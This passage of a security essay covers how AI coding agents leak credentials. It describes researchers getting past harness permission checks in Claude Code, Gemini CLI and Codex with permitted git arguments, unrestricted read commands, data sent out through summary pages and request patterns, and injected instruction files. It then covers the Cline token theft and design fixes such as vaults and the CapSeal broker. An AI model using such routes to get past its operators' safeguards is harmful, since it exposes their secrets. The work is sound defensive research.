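If the model complies, the harness can still block the action. Elad Meged of Novee Security looked for ways around this block in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), he tested the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations. Novee (2026) describes a fault common to all three products, in which one component marked something a stranger had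 influenced as safe and another then used it with greater authority.

Claude Code's add-on runs without anyone to approve each action, so Anthropic has to approve some actions in advance. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a detailed set of notes on the talk, these included git commands for saving and uploading changes. Each command had to pass 23 checks, mainly for characters and patterns that could slip in a second command. Meged didn't need a second command, because one of the permitted git commands accepts an argument that names a program to run. The argument passed the checks, and git ran the program. On Anthropic's own repository, this exposed every secret in the workflow.

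Anthropic then removed git and most other commands from the shell. But Claude Code also had a built-in list of more than 40 read-only commands that it ran without asking. A second, shorter list confined such commands to the project folder. Claude could use the commands missing from the second list to read any file on the runner, including the record of the environment that held the secrets. Anthropic replied that it had never intended the folder restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged found one in a reporting option that copied the result of every tool call to the job's summary page. RyotaK had also found secrets leaking through the public summary page.

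Anthropic blocked that way of sending the secret out but did not stop Claude from reading it. In the third round, Meged extracted the secret through the pattern of Claude's requests to a public website that Claude Code had approved in advance. Help Net Security quotes him as saying this channel involved no connection to an attacker, no writes and no logs.

Someone who reviewed either of these rules alone could fairly have approved it. Letting an agent read a file without asking is reasonable if nothing it reads will leave the machine, and publishing a report of the agent's work is reasonable if the agent hasn't read anything secret. But each rule can break the condition that makes the other safe, and the harness never checked the two together.

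Each patch closed the command or exit in the latest report but left the secrets on the runner, so the vulnerability reappeared elsewhere. Meged told Help Net Security that he also used the patches to decide where to look next, since each one revealed what Anthropic now considered safe. He didn't think the fixes were lazy, and he thought Anthropic was right to pay him for each finding. But he complained that paying bug by bug lets a vendor treat each finding as closed while the underlying exposure remains.

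Novee read secrets from the parent process in Gemini CLI, where the operator could limit the agent to a short list of commands. Google recommended this configuration for jobs that handle untrusted text. But according to the notes on the talk, Gemini CLI checked the list only when it registered its tools, not when it ran a command. Google issued an advisory and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust.

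The Codex case involved two agents in a workflow that looked for duplicate issues. The first agent, which was supposed to have no tools or authority, read the stranger's issue and classified it. An ordinary program checked the classification, and then a second agent, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. But both agents worked in the same folder, and Codex automatically loads an instruction file from that folder. The first agent could write to that file. The program examined only the classification and found nothing wrong with it, and the second agent followed the stranger's instructions in the file. OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only, and protected the instruction file.

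*IssueTrojanBench* gives broader evidence that the harness may contribute little protection. Singh, Yang and Chen found that every rejection in their tests came from the models rather than the harnesses' own defences.

Some harnesses run a stranger's code before the model has read anything. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws across seven coding agents that let the git configuration in someone else's repository run commands. Four had no patch when the article appeared. Anthropic received three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 of code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code loaded a project's settings and ran a command from them before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Novee found a flaw in Gemini CLI's start-up that also required no model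 interaction. These attacks don't depend on the model, so a thief needs only the other four conditions, and a better-trained model can't prevent the theft.

A harness can reliably refuse commands if the agent's job doesn't require running any, as in OpenAI's labelling workflow after Depi's report. But if the agent has to run tests, the vendor has to predict what every permitted command could do in combination with every other. RyotaK alone has reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let an attacker bypass Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands. Anthropic fixed the ones described here, but a team would be unwise to assume that nobody will find another.

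### The credential and the way out

An operator can remove a credential from the runtime without judging any text or command. Anthropic writes that credentials which never enter the sandbox can't leave it, whether a user, an attacker or a model looking for an unexpected way to finish its task tries to take them. This is the strongest reason to work on reachability first. Removing the credential takes some engineering, because the agent still needs to use a model and upload its changes, but the operator can test the result by searching the runtime for the value.

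The ways a secret can leave are harder to remove, because a coding agent has to publish something to be useful. RyotaK found that even a GitHub command for viewing an issue could send a secret to an outside server, because it accepted a web address where a user would normally give the issue's number. Anthropic put the command behind a small program that accepts only a number. That fix is fairly dependable because an issue number leaves little room for anything else. But a pull request needs room for code and an explanation, and no comparable rule would allow both and exclude every encoded password.

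An operator can also make a stolen credential less useful. Daelman recommends GitHub's option to accept a token only from certain internet addresses, which would stop a thief from using it on a computer elsewhere. The restriction wouldn't help if the attacker can make the agent use the token from the runner itself.

### Clinejection and the stolen publishing token

Daelman, RyotaK and Meged are researchers who reported these flaws to the vendors, as did Guan with Comment and Control and Depi with Codex. Their work shows that theft was possible, and in some cases that it worked on a vendor's real repository. But in the attack on Cline in early 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered package, which developers then installed.

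On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent, Claude Code, to sort its GitHub issues and gave it permission to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the workflow inserted the issue's title into the prompt. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

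The job shared GitHub's cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The publishing job restored files from that cache while holding publishing credentials, which gave an attacker the same route as in the Codex chain. Someone checking only the first job's secrets would have found little to worry about, because it had an Anthropic API key and a GITHUB_TOKEN with limited permissions, and it couldn't push code.

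Cline kept its nightly and production releases in separate workflows, but according to *Clinejection*, this gave little protection. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single extension, so the token for the nightly version could also publish the production version. On npm, both versions of Cline's command-line tool were the same package, so one token covered both. Maintainers had to approve a production release in Cline's own workflow, but a thief with the token could publish directly to the registry without their approval.

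Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and got no substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials.

By then, someone else had probably got into Cline's nightly job. Khan noticed strange failures in the job between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of a cache-poisoning tool that he had published. The day after his article appeared, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked, and he passed the message on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced every publishing credential and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

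The reply was wrong about the npm token, because Cline had deleted a different one and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

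The altered package had the same program file as the previous version, plus an installation script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Rizwan calls this benign and writes that Cline delivered no malicious code to anyone. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the package as malicious code. Rizwan is right that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the consequences were mild, but the database's label is fairer because an intruder chose what to install on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, and could have chosen something much worse.

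Someone certainly stole and used the token, but the role of prompt injection is less certain. Khan writes that it is unclear whether the intruder came in through the sorting agent, though he considers it the most obvious route. RyotaK lists the incident as a real exploitation of a misconfiguration similar to the one in Anthropic's example. Neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies the issue that would have started the attack. The case is good evidence that attackers steal and use publishing credentials through weaknesses in automated jobs, and somewhat weaker evidence that they get in by persuading an agent.

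Cline now publishes through OIDC, with a short-lived credential for each release, instead of keeping a long-lived npm token. Under this system, a token copied in early February would have been useless by the 17th. Short-lived credentials wouldn't stop an intruder inside the nightly job, but Cline also stopped using GitHub's cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. It removed the sorting agent and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell.

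## Keeping reasoning, code execution and credentials apart

An agent that fixes failing tests needs a shell, so its operator has to decide where to put three things: the reasoning (the model and its harness), the code the agent runs in the shell, and the credentials the job uses. Any two of these can share a machine or be kept apart, so there are three possible separations. People often confuse these separations, and a team that has achieved one can easily believe it has achieved all three.

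### Three separations

Separating reasoning from code execution means running the harness outside the sandbox where the agent's commands run. A hostile program in the sandbox then can't tamper with the harness directly, and the model API key can stay outside with the harness.

Separating code execution from credentials means that no program the agent can start is able to read a credential's value. This separation was missing in the thefts described so far.

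Separating reasoning from credentials means keeping the values out of the prompt, and preferably out of the harness too.

Suppose a team moves the harness of its test-fixing agent to a separate server but leaves a database password in the sandbox's environment because the tests need it. This separates reasoning from code execution, but it doesn't separate code execution from credentials. An instruction planted in a test file can still lead the model to request a command that prints the environment. The harness sends the command to the sandbox and returns the output as it would a test result, so the password is now in the prompt as well as the sandbox.

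Keeping a credential out of the conversation doesn't hide it from code running in the sandbox. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents a runtime that supplies a GitHub token to the sandbox as an environment variable without storing it in the saved conversation. This prevents one kind of accidental copy, but a command in the sandbox could presumably print the token. Similarly, a key in the prompt reaches the sandbox as soon as the model includes it in a command.

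### Managed Agents, before and after the split

Anthropic released Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers for other companies, as a public beta in April 2026. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the design the company tried first and the one that replaced it.

The first design put the harness, the sandbox and the session record in a single container. This let the harness edit files directly, and the engineers had no connections between services to design. But if the container failed, the session was lost, and to find out why, an engineer had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data.

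The container also held credentials, alongside the code Claude had just written. An attacker therefore needed only one prompt injection that persuaded Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions and assign them work.

Anthropic could have given the tokens narrower permissions, which it calls an obvious mitigation. It didn't want to depend on this because a narrow token is safe only if Claude can't find anything harmful to do with it, and Claude keeps getting more capable. That is a good reason not to rely on narrow permissions alone, but a leaked token can still do much less damage if it opens one repository rather than fifty.

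In the redesign, the harness runs outside the container and calls it as it would any other tool. It sends the name of a tool and an input, and gets back a string. If the container dies in the middle of a test run, Claude sees a failed tool call and can ask for a new container. The record of the session also sits outside, so a replacement harness can pick up where a crashed one stopped. (A later section deals with that record.)

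This design separates reasoning from code execution, but that alone doesn't protect tokens. Anthropic could have moved the harness out of the container and left every token inside. It protects tokens separately, with one solution for tools the agent reaches over the network and another for git.

### One tool call through the proxy

Suppose Claude has fixed the login module and wants to open a pull request through GitHub's MCP server. The developer has already stored a GitHub token in a vault, a separate service that keeps credentials and controls their use, and has linked the token to that server's web address. The agent's configuration lists the address but no token. When starting the session, the developer names the vault. The call then goes as follows:

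1. Claude outputs a tool call containing the title and description of the pull request.
2. The call goes to a proxy, a program that forwards requests, along with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy looks in the session's vaults for a credential that matches the server's address.
4. The proxy adds the credential to the request and sends it to the server.
5. The result comes back to the harness, which adds it to the prompt.

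The sandbox is not involved in this, and Anthropic says that the harness never receives the credential either. If both statements are right, this route keeps reasoning, code execution and credentials apart from one another. A hijacked Claude could still request a harmful pull request, but it would have no token to leak in the description.

Many command-line programs don't use MCP and expect to find a key in an environment variable. For these, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a stand-in value that the sandbox holds in place of the key. When a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy swaps in the real key, a technique the next section covers in more detail. Some programs, however, use their key only once, to obtain a temporary token, and then work with the token. Anthropic warns that the proxy changes only outgoing requests, so the temporary token arrives in the sandbox unaltered.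 A team could check that its long-lived key was in the vault and overlook a working token in the same container as the agent's code. Anthropic advises making the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the resulting token in the vault.

The vault also does little to stop colleagues from using each other's credentials. hi120ki points out in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that anyone with an API key for the workspace can attach any of its vaults to a session. An engineer could therefore have an agent read personnel files with a human resources colleague's token, without seeing the token. hi120ki proposes letting only administrators use Anthropic's console and giving everyone else an interface that registers and uses their own credentials.

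### Could code in the sandbox read the repository token?

Git needs a different solution because the agent runs it inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's April account, the service uses the repository's token to clone the repository while setting up the sandbox, then wires the token "into the local git remote". The agent can then pull and push without handling the token.

A git remote is a stored address that git downloads from and uploads to. Git keeps it in an ordinary text file in the project folder, and a common way to add a token is to write it into the address. If Anthropic did that, any program in the sandbox could read the token from the file. The agent could still push without handling the token, but Anthropic's statement in the same post that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox would be false.

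Other descriptions point to a safer design. *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be Anthropic's but is available as a copy on a third party's server, states that the token never enters the container because a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it to Git requests after they leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) also places repository tokens in a separate vault. *Accessing GitHub*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, explains that the service uses the token to clone and push, but not where it keeps the token.

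These accounts may differ because the April wording loosely described a remote that points to the proxy, or because Anthropic later changed the design. The service more likely uses the proxy today, since the later and more specific descriptions agree on it, but those descriptions all seem to come from Anthropic, which built the service.

The most detailed outside test is Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Pluto's researchers started sessions in April and ran commands from inside the sandbox. They tried to get around the network controls by removing the proxy settings, connecting directly to outside addresses and contacting the cloud provider's internal service for machine credentials, but every attempt failed.

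The researchers did find a credential in the sandbox, a token for the proxy that handles outgoing traffic. It was stored in the environment variables, where any program in the sandbox could read it. The token was valid for four hours and listed the organisation's identifier and every address the sandbox was allowed to contact. These were the one address the researchers had permitted and six more for Anthropic's own operations. When the researchers tried the token from another container, the proxy refused it, because it checks which container is presenting the token. The token is therefore reachable under the definition used here, but of little use to a thief elsewhere. An attacker could mainly use it to learn where stolen data could be sent.

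Pluto calls the vault the platform's strongest security property and writes that its secrets never enter the sandbox. Its published tests support the claims about the network much better than this one. They don't include putting a known secret in a vault, or attaching a repository token, and then searching the sandbox for the value. Instead, Pluto quotes Anthropic's engineering post. hi120ki's review also repeats Anthropic's description, including the detail about the git remote, and concludes that code in the sandbox cannot reach credentials. The evidence that Managed Agents keeps vault secrets and repository tokens separate from code is therefore currently limited to Anthropic's own statements.

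A customer could check much of this separation in an afternoon by attaching a disposable token to a test repository and searching the sandbox's variables, files and processes for it. Finding the token would show that the separation had failed, but the search could miss a token that was still reachable.

Pluto's tests confirmed that anything a customer puts directly into the sandbox can be read there, including files, variables and the system prompt, so the vault protects only the credentials that customers store in it.

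### Time to first token

Splitting the service also reduced the time to first token, which is how long a session waits between accepting work and producing the first piece of its response. Anthropic measured a drop of roughly 60% in the median and over 90% in the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed.

In the first design, every session had to start a container, clone the repository and fetch waiting messages before the model could start, even if the session only needed to answer a question. Now the model can start as soon as the harness has the messages, and a session that never runs a command needs no container.

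The speedup comes from separating reasoning from code execution. Moving the credentials didn't cause it, and sending a request through a proxy would normally slow it slightly. The figures come from Anthropic's own testing, and it didn't publish the times in seconds or a breakdown by type of job. A coding agent that begins by running the tests probably gains less than these figures, because it soon has to wait for the sandbox. Still, a security team that needs other engineers to do the redesign can offer them the speedup as well as better security.

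### Cowork and the host's keychain

Other products divide the parts differently. Some keep credentials away from the code while leaving the harness beside it.

| Arrangement | Where the harness runs | Where the agent's code runs | Where the credentials are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, first design | One container | The same container | The same container |
| Managed Agents, redesigned | Anthropic's servers, outside the container | A container | A vault, according to Anthropic |
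| Claude Cowork, first version | A virtual machine | The same virtual machine | The host's keychain |
| Claude Cowork, later version | The user's computer | A virtual machine | The host's keychain |
| Self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic's servers | The customer's machine | Largely the customer's choice |
| Terok | A container | The same container | A vault on the host |

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Its users often can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic decided not to rely on them to approve each one. The first version ran everything in a virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, files and list of processes. On the user's computer, it could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude settings. The user's credentials stayed on the host computer in the keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual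 machine received only a limited session token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

In that version, the harness and the code it ran shared a runtime, but the user's credentials were outside it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* describes a virtual machine with few internal defences. It has no firewall rules, and a background program runs with full administrator rights. Pluto concludes that security depends on the outer boundary. Anthropic gives a similar account and says it deliberately kept the inner defences minimal.

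Anthropic later moved the harness from the virtual machine to the host for reliability. Previously, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. Commands still run inside the virtual machine, which limits their access to files and the network. Anthropic judges that the change had minimal security impact.

This is plausible for commands, but it is Anthropic's own assessment. The company had also pointed out an advantage of Cowork's first version, which had no privileged process outside the sandbox to decide whether each command must run inside it. Claude Code has such a process, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. A harness on the host also reads text from the virtual machine, and a flaw in how it handles that text would now affect the user's computer directly. Novee's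 findings suggest that such flaws are fairly common in harnesses.

Anthropic separately moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. It now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. A call to one of these servers runs outside the virtual machine, so the user's credentials are safe from it only if the server's code handles them properly.

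### Self-hosted sandboxes

In May 2026, Anthropic began letting Managed Agents customers run the sandbox themselves. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the harness stays on Anthropic's servers, while the agent's tools run on the customer's own machines or with a hosting company such as Cloudflare or Vercel. On the customer's side, a program called a worker collects each tool call from a queue, runs it and sends back the result.

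Moving the sandbox from Anthropic to a customer's machine puts reasoning and code execution in different companies. The move doesn't by itself keep credentials away from the agent, although VentureBeat reported that the arrangement lets an agent complete tool calls without holding the keys. The customer's machine may well have more production credentials on it than a fresh container at Anthropic, and code that runs there can read whatever the customer has left accessible.

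Anthropic's *Security model* leaves much of this work to the customer, who has to restrict the sandbox's network access and secure its software, which Anthropic doesn't inspect. To use the stand-in values described above, the customer also has to run a proxy that swaps in the real keys. Some hosting companies supply one, and Anthropic says Vercel's firewall adds credentials at the network boundary.

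The worker uses a new credential, an environment key, to collect jobs from the queue. If the agent's code can read this key, an injection in one session could affect other sessions that use the same queue. Anthropic tells customers to keep the key in a secrets manager instead of a file or the sandbox's software image, and to use separate environments for groups of users who shouldn't trust one another. The worker can also use a session-specific secret instead of the shared key.

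Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* states that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, including any password in a file that the agent opens. The promise in Anthropic's announcement that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter therefore holds only for the stored copies.

### Terok

Terok, an open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built at a German research centre, keeps reasoning and code execution together. It runs an unmodified agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, in the same container as every command the agent issues. A developer can start a separate container for each task and let the agents work without having to approve their actions.

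The researchers treat everything in the container as untrusted, including the model and the code it writes. They trust the host, its kernel and the software that isolates the container. The container alone was not enough, though they had first expected it to be. It protects only what is outside it, and the agent still needed a key for its model and a way to share its work.

They therefore put a vault on the host, outside the container. When the agent contacts its model's provider, a proxy replaces a placeholder key with the real one. This hides the key from the software that has to use it, even though the harness and the agent's code share a runtime. If the vault failed, a firewall meant to block outside addresses unless the user allows them would make the key harder to send out.

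Terok handles git more strictly than Managed Agents does. It gives each task its own copy of the repository on the host, and the agent pulls from and pushes to this copy. The developer reviews the result and decides what to forward to the real repository. A hijacked agent therefore has no token to steal and can't publish through a proxy that uses the token on its behalf. This setup is less convenient because of the review step and because Terok can't yet pass issues or pull requests between the agent and GitHub.

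The design is well matched to the attacks described earlier, and anyone can inspect the code. But Vyskočil and colleagues report no tests against an attacker. Readers have to rely on the developers' reasoning about how each safeguard works, much as they do with Anthropic's vault.

### Separation in time

Terok uses the developer's git credentials on the host to copy the repository before it starts the container, so the agent starts with the files but no credentials. The same approach can work within a single machine if a setup script uses a secret and the operator removes the secret before the agent starts. For example, the script might download a company's private packages with a registry password that the agent never needs.

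This takes little effort and requires no proxy, but the removal has to be complete. The setup script may have saved the password in a package manager's settings, a git remote's address or a log, and a process that is still running may have kept it in its environment. If the operator saves an image of the machine to make later jobs start faster, every one of those jobs will include any copy left on the disk. The safest way is to do the setup on one machine and copy only the required files to another.

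The setup script must also avoid running third-party code while the password is present. Installing a package can run a script that its author wrote, and a malicious script could steal the password before the agent starts. An operator can reduce this risk by using the password only to download packages, then removing it before running their installation scripts.

Separation in time works only for credentials the agent doesn't need after it starts. In Managed Agents, the same token clones the repository and pushes the finished branch, perhaps hours later, so removing it after setup would leave the agent unable to push. A customer can replace the token while the session is running.

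An operator can also use the credential only after the agent has finished. Once the agent's sandbox shuts down, a separate job with a repository token uploads the branch. The agent never shares a runtime with the token, but the later job has to treat the agent's files as untrusted and avoid running them, or it will be as exposed as Cline's nightly release job was.

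## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

When an agent needs a credential while working, a trusted program called a broker can hold the credential and use it on the agent's behalf without showing the agent its value. The agent requests an action, and if the broker allows it, the broker carries it out and returns the result.

### Keys, forwarding proxies and brokers

Suppose an agent has to call a paid web service. If the operator gives it the key, the agent can make any request the key permits, and it can also copy the key into a pull request.

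A forwarding proxy, like the ones in Managed Agents and Terok, replaces a placeholder in the program's request with the real key after the request leaves the sandbox. Web traffic is normally encrypted all the way to the server, which would prevent this swap. The operator therefore has to either point the program at the proxy's address instead of the server's or make the sandbox trust a certificate that the proxy presents in the server's place.

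The swap keeps the key secret only if the proxy checks where each request is going. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could send the stand-in value to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key. An approved server could also expose the key if it has a debugging page that repeats each request's headers, so the proxy has to check responses as well.

Even with both checks in place, the agent can send any request to the approved server. If the proxy holds a GitHub token that can delete branches, the agent can delete branches. A broker also limits which requests the agent can make. It might let the agent open pull requests in one repository and do nothing else, even though the broker's token allows much more.

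### CapSeal, from registration to audit

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) describes a broker of this kind and presents a working prototype. The agent uses the broker through MCP, so it looks like an ordinary set of tools. *CapSeal* assumes that an attacker can influence everything the agent reads and can make the agent ask the broker for anything. It also assumes that the broker, its store of secrets, and the operating system's separation between programs can be trusted.

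A request goes through six stages:

1. **Register.** The agent's side opens a session with the broker over a local socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The operating system tells the broker which process is at the other end, so a program can't pretend to be a different one.
2. **Request a capability.** A capability is permission to perform one kind of action with one credential. The agent names the credential and proposes limits, such as which server it wants to contact.
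3. **Policy check.** The broker compares the proposal with the operator's rules. It can grant the capability, refuse it or require further approval. If it grants the capability, the agent gets a handle, which refers to the capability but doesn't reveal the credential.
4. **Invoke.** The agent sends the handle back with the details of the action it wants.
5. **Mediated execution.** The broker checks the details against the capability, adds the credential, performs the action and removes any secrets from the output.
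6. **Audit.** The broker records what happened and can produce evidence that nobody has altered the record, which a later section explains.

CapSeal ties each handle to one session and one channel, so a stranger who finds a handle in a pull-request comment can't use it as they could a bearer token. Each handle also has an expiry time and a limit on how often the agent can use it. Each use must include a sequence number higher than the last, a value the broker hasn't seen before, and a recent timestamp.

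These measures offer less protection against a hostile program on the agent's own machine. A test that the agent runs under the same account could presumably register its own session and request the same capability. The operator therefore has to choose limits that are acceptable even if the agent's code is malicious.

### One request with a fixed destination

Jin and colleagues give an example in which an agent calls a language model through a web service. The capability fixes the following parts of the request:

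| Part of the request | What the capability permits |
|---|---|
| Credential | The secret named OPENAI_API_KEY |
| Method | POST, which sends data to the server |
| Host | api.example.com |
| Path | /v1/chat/completions |
| Body | Data that fits the schema ChatCompletionRequest.v1 |

A schema lists the fields that the body may contain and the type of value in each.

Planted text might lead the agent to use its handle with an attacker's server as the host. When the agent invokes the capability, the broker compares the method, host and path with the permitted values. Because the host doesn't match, the broker rejects the request before using the key. The same check blocks a request to a path that isn't permitted on the right server.

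The agent could instead request a new capability that names the attacker's server from the start. The host would then match at invocation, so the comparison there wouldn't stop the attack. The policy check has to refuse the request, which it can do only if the operator has specified which servers may receive that key. If the operator approves whatever limits the agent proposes, the system will send the key to any server the agent names, as a forwarding proxy would.

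The broker also limits the size of the request body, allows only certain headers and rejects any login header that the agent supplies. The paper is inconsistent about when the broker checks the schema. One passage puts the check after the broker adds the key to the request, while another says a failed check ends the request before the broker uses the key. The second order is safer, because a bug or an error message can't expose a key that the broker hasn't yet fetched.

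A schema can require a message to be text, but a copy of the company's source code would pass that check just as a sensible question would. Restricting the format of a request therefore protects the key much better than it protects data the agent can read.

### Why the broker runs SSH commands itself

When a user logs in to another machine over SSH, their computer signs some data to prove that it has a private key. Developers often keep the key in a helper program called ssh-agent (unrelated to AI agents), which signs data for other programs through a local socket.

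An operator could lend this socket to a coding agent without letting it read the key. But the agent could then log in to every server that accepts the key and run any command the account permits. The helper program signs the login but doesn't receive the commands that follow, so it can't limit them. Jin and colleagues consider restrictions on this kind of lending hard to enforce, so their broker makes the connection and runs the command itself.

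In CapSeal, an SSH capability specifies one server, one user account, and how the command must begin. In the paper's example, the agent can add up to three arguments and receives at most 2,048 bytes of output. The broker also checks the server's key, so an attacker can't redirect the connection to another machine with the same name. Teams whose tools rely on using the socket will have to change how they work.

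Fixing only the beginning of a command can still be dangerous. Novee's attack on Claude Code used a permitted git command with an argument that named another program to run, which takes fewer than three arguments. An operator who needs the agent to read a server's log would do better to permit one complete command that prints the log.

### What the tests could tell apart

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines, B1 and B2, which they hardly describe. In both, the agent had direct access to the secret. For both web requests (HTTP) and SSH, they tried a legitimate task, a prompt asking the agent to reveal the credential, and a prompt asking it to use the credential on a forbidden server or for a forbidden action. Judging by the confidence intervals, they ran about 100 trials of each combination.

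| Outcome | B1 | B2 | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use, HTTP or SSH | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The systems differ only in their HTTP leakage results. The design nearly guarantees the prototype's result, since an agent can't print a key it never had. The test is useful for checking that the prototype doesn't leak the key by accident, but a simple forwarding proxy, which the comparison didn't include, might also have scored 0%.

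The SSH leakage test can't show that CapSeal protects SSH keys better, because neither baseline leaked one. The results for unauthorised use are more disappointing, because blocking forbidden requests should be CapSeal's main advantage over a forwarding proxy, and no forbidden requests succeeded with the baselines either. None succeeded with CapSeal in about 100 trials, but the 95% confidence interval still allows a true success rate of up to 3.7%. The argument that CapSeal's limits work therefore depends on the logic of its checks. A more informative test would put the same hijacked agent behind CapSeal and behind a forwarding proxy, and count the harmful requests that each let through.

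The speed measurements are more useful, with 500 trials for each system and protocol. CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. That nearly doubled the time for HTTP, from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds, but only because the test server was on the same machine. A coding agent usually waits seconds for its model, so nobody would notice the difference. The SSH figure leaves out the time to connect and log in, and neither figure includes any delay for human approval.

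CapSeal also had a lower median than two other systems that check an agent's actions. The researchers had reconstructed simplified versions of those systems from public descriptions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the originals. For the slowest 5% of SSH commands, CapSeal was slightly slower than both.

### How long a credential lives and who holds it

A team whose tokens expire after an hour may wonder whether it still needs a broker. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says people often treat two decisions as one: how long a credential lasts, and whether the agent ever holds it.

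| | The agent holds the credential | A broker holds the credential |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts for months | A stolen copy works until someone revokes it | The agent has nothing to copy, but a theft from the broker gives lasting access |
| It lasts for minutes | A stolen copy works until it expires | The agent has nothing to copy, and a copy stolen from the broker soon expires |

Thakker insists on never giving an agent a long-lived secret. In the best arrangement he describes, the proxy confirms which agent is calling, obtains a short-lived credential for that one call and attaches it to the request. For services that accept only a fixed key, he sees a proxy as the only way to keep the key from the agent.

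A short-lived access token's expiry time can be misleading if the agent also holds a refresh token, which many services issue so that a program can get a new access token without asking the user to log in again. The refresh token may last for months. If both tokens are in the same settings file, a thief can copy them and keep renewing the access. Thakker calls a refresh token in the agent's environment "a long-lived secret by another name". The OIDC request token described earlier creates a similar problem because it can also be used to get new credentials.

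PromptQL's *How to Automate API Authentication for AI Agents* (2026), a software vendor's guide, recommends issuing a new refresh token at every renewal and cancelling the old one. If a thief renews first, the developer's next renewal fails, which may reveal the theft. But the thief can keep renewing until somebody investigates. Keeping the refresh token in a broker, where the agent cannot read it, avoids this problem.

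Thakker also recommends tying a token to the machine or container that requested it. In one method, the issuing server links the token to a certificate, and a service that receives the token requires the caller to prove it has the matching private key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. The private key needs protection too, because a thief who copies both can pass the check. It is preferably kept in a chip that signs data without releasing the key.

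A service can also check which machine or container a request comes from. Anthropic's outgoing proxy made this check when Pluto's researchers tried to use its token from another container. Neither method stops a hijacked agent from using the token where it is.

### Five minutes from search to vault

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out break-ins, officially for security testing. The attackers had it search GitHub for application secrets, which programs use to log in to a company's cloud services. They didn't need prompt injection because the agents worked for them from the start.

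According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), attackers had been using ARTEX this way since August. They took storage keys, keys for AI services and secrets from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing credentials. In one case, an agent went from searching GitHub to taking data from a vault in five minutes.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* adds that the agent's first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface. The agent corrected them and got in about 28 seconds later. The article was sponsored by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. Both articles link the case to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar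 datos* (2026) also points out that the five minutes come from a single case and are not an average. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports another case, in which a group needed almost three hours to gain privileged access, but it had to guess passwords first.

A one-hour expiry offers little protection against a thief who needs only five minutes. If the thief obtains the token at a random moment in its life, the token has a 55/60 chance, or about 92%, of having at least five minutes left. For a 15-minute token, the chance is 10/15, or about 67%. A thief who has prepared the next steps needs less time, and a hijacked agent is likely to hand over a newly issued token.

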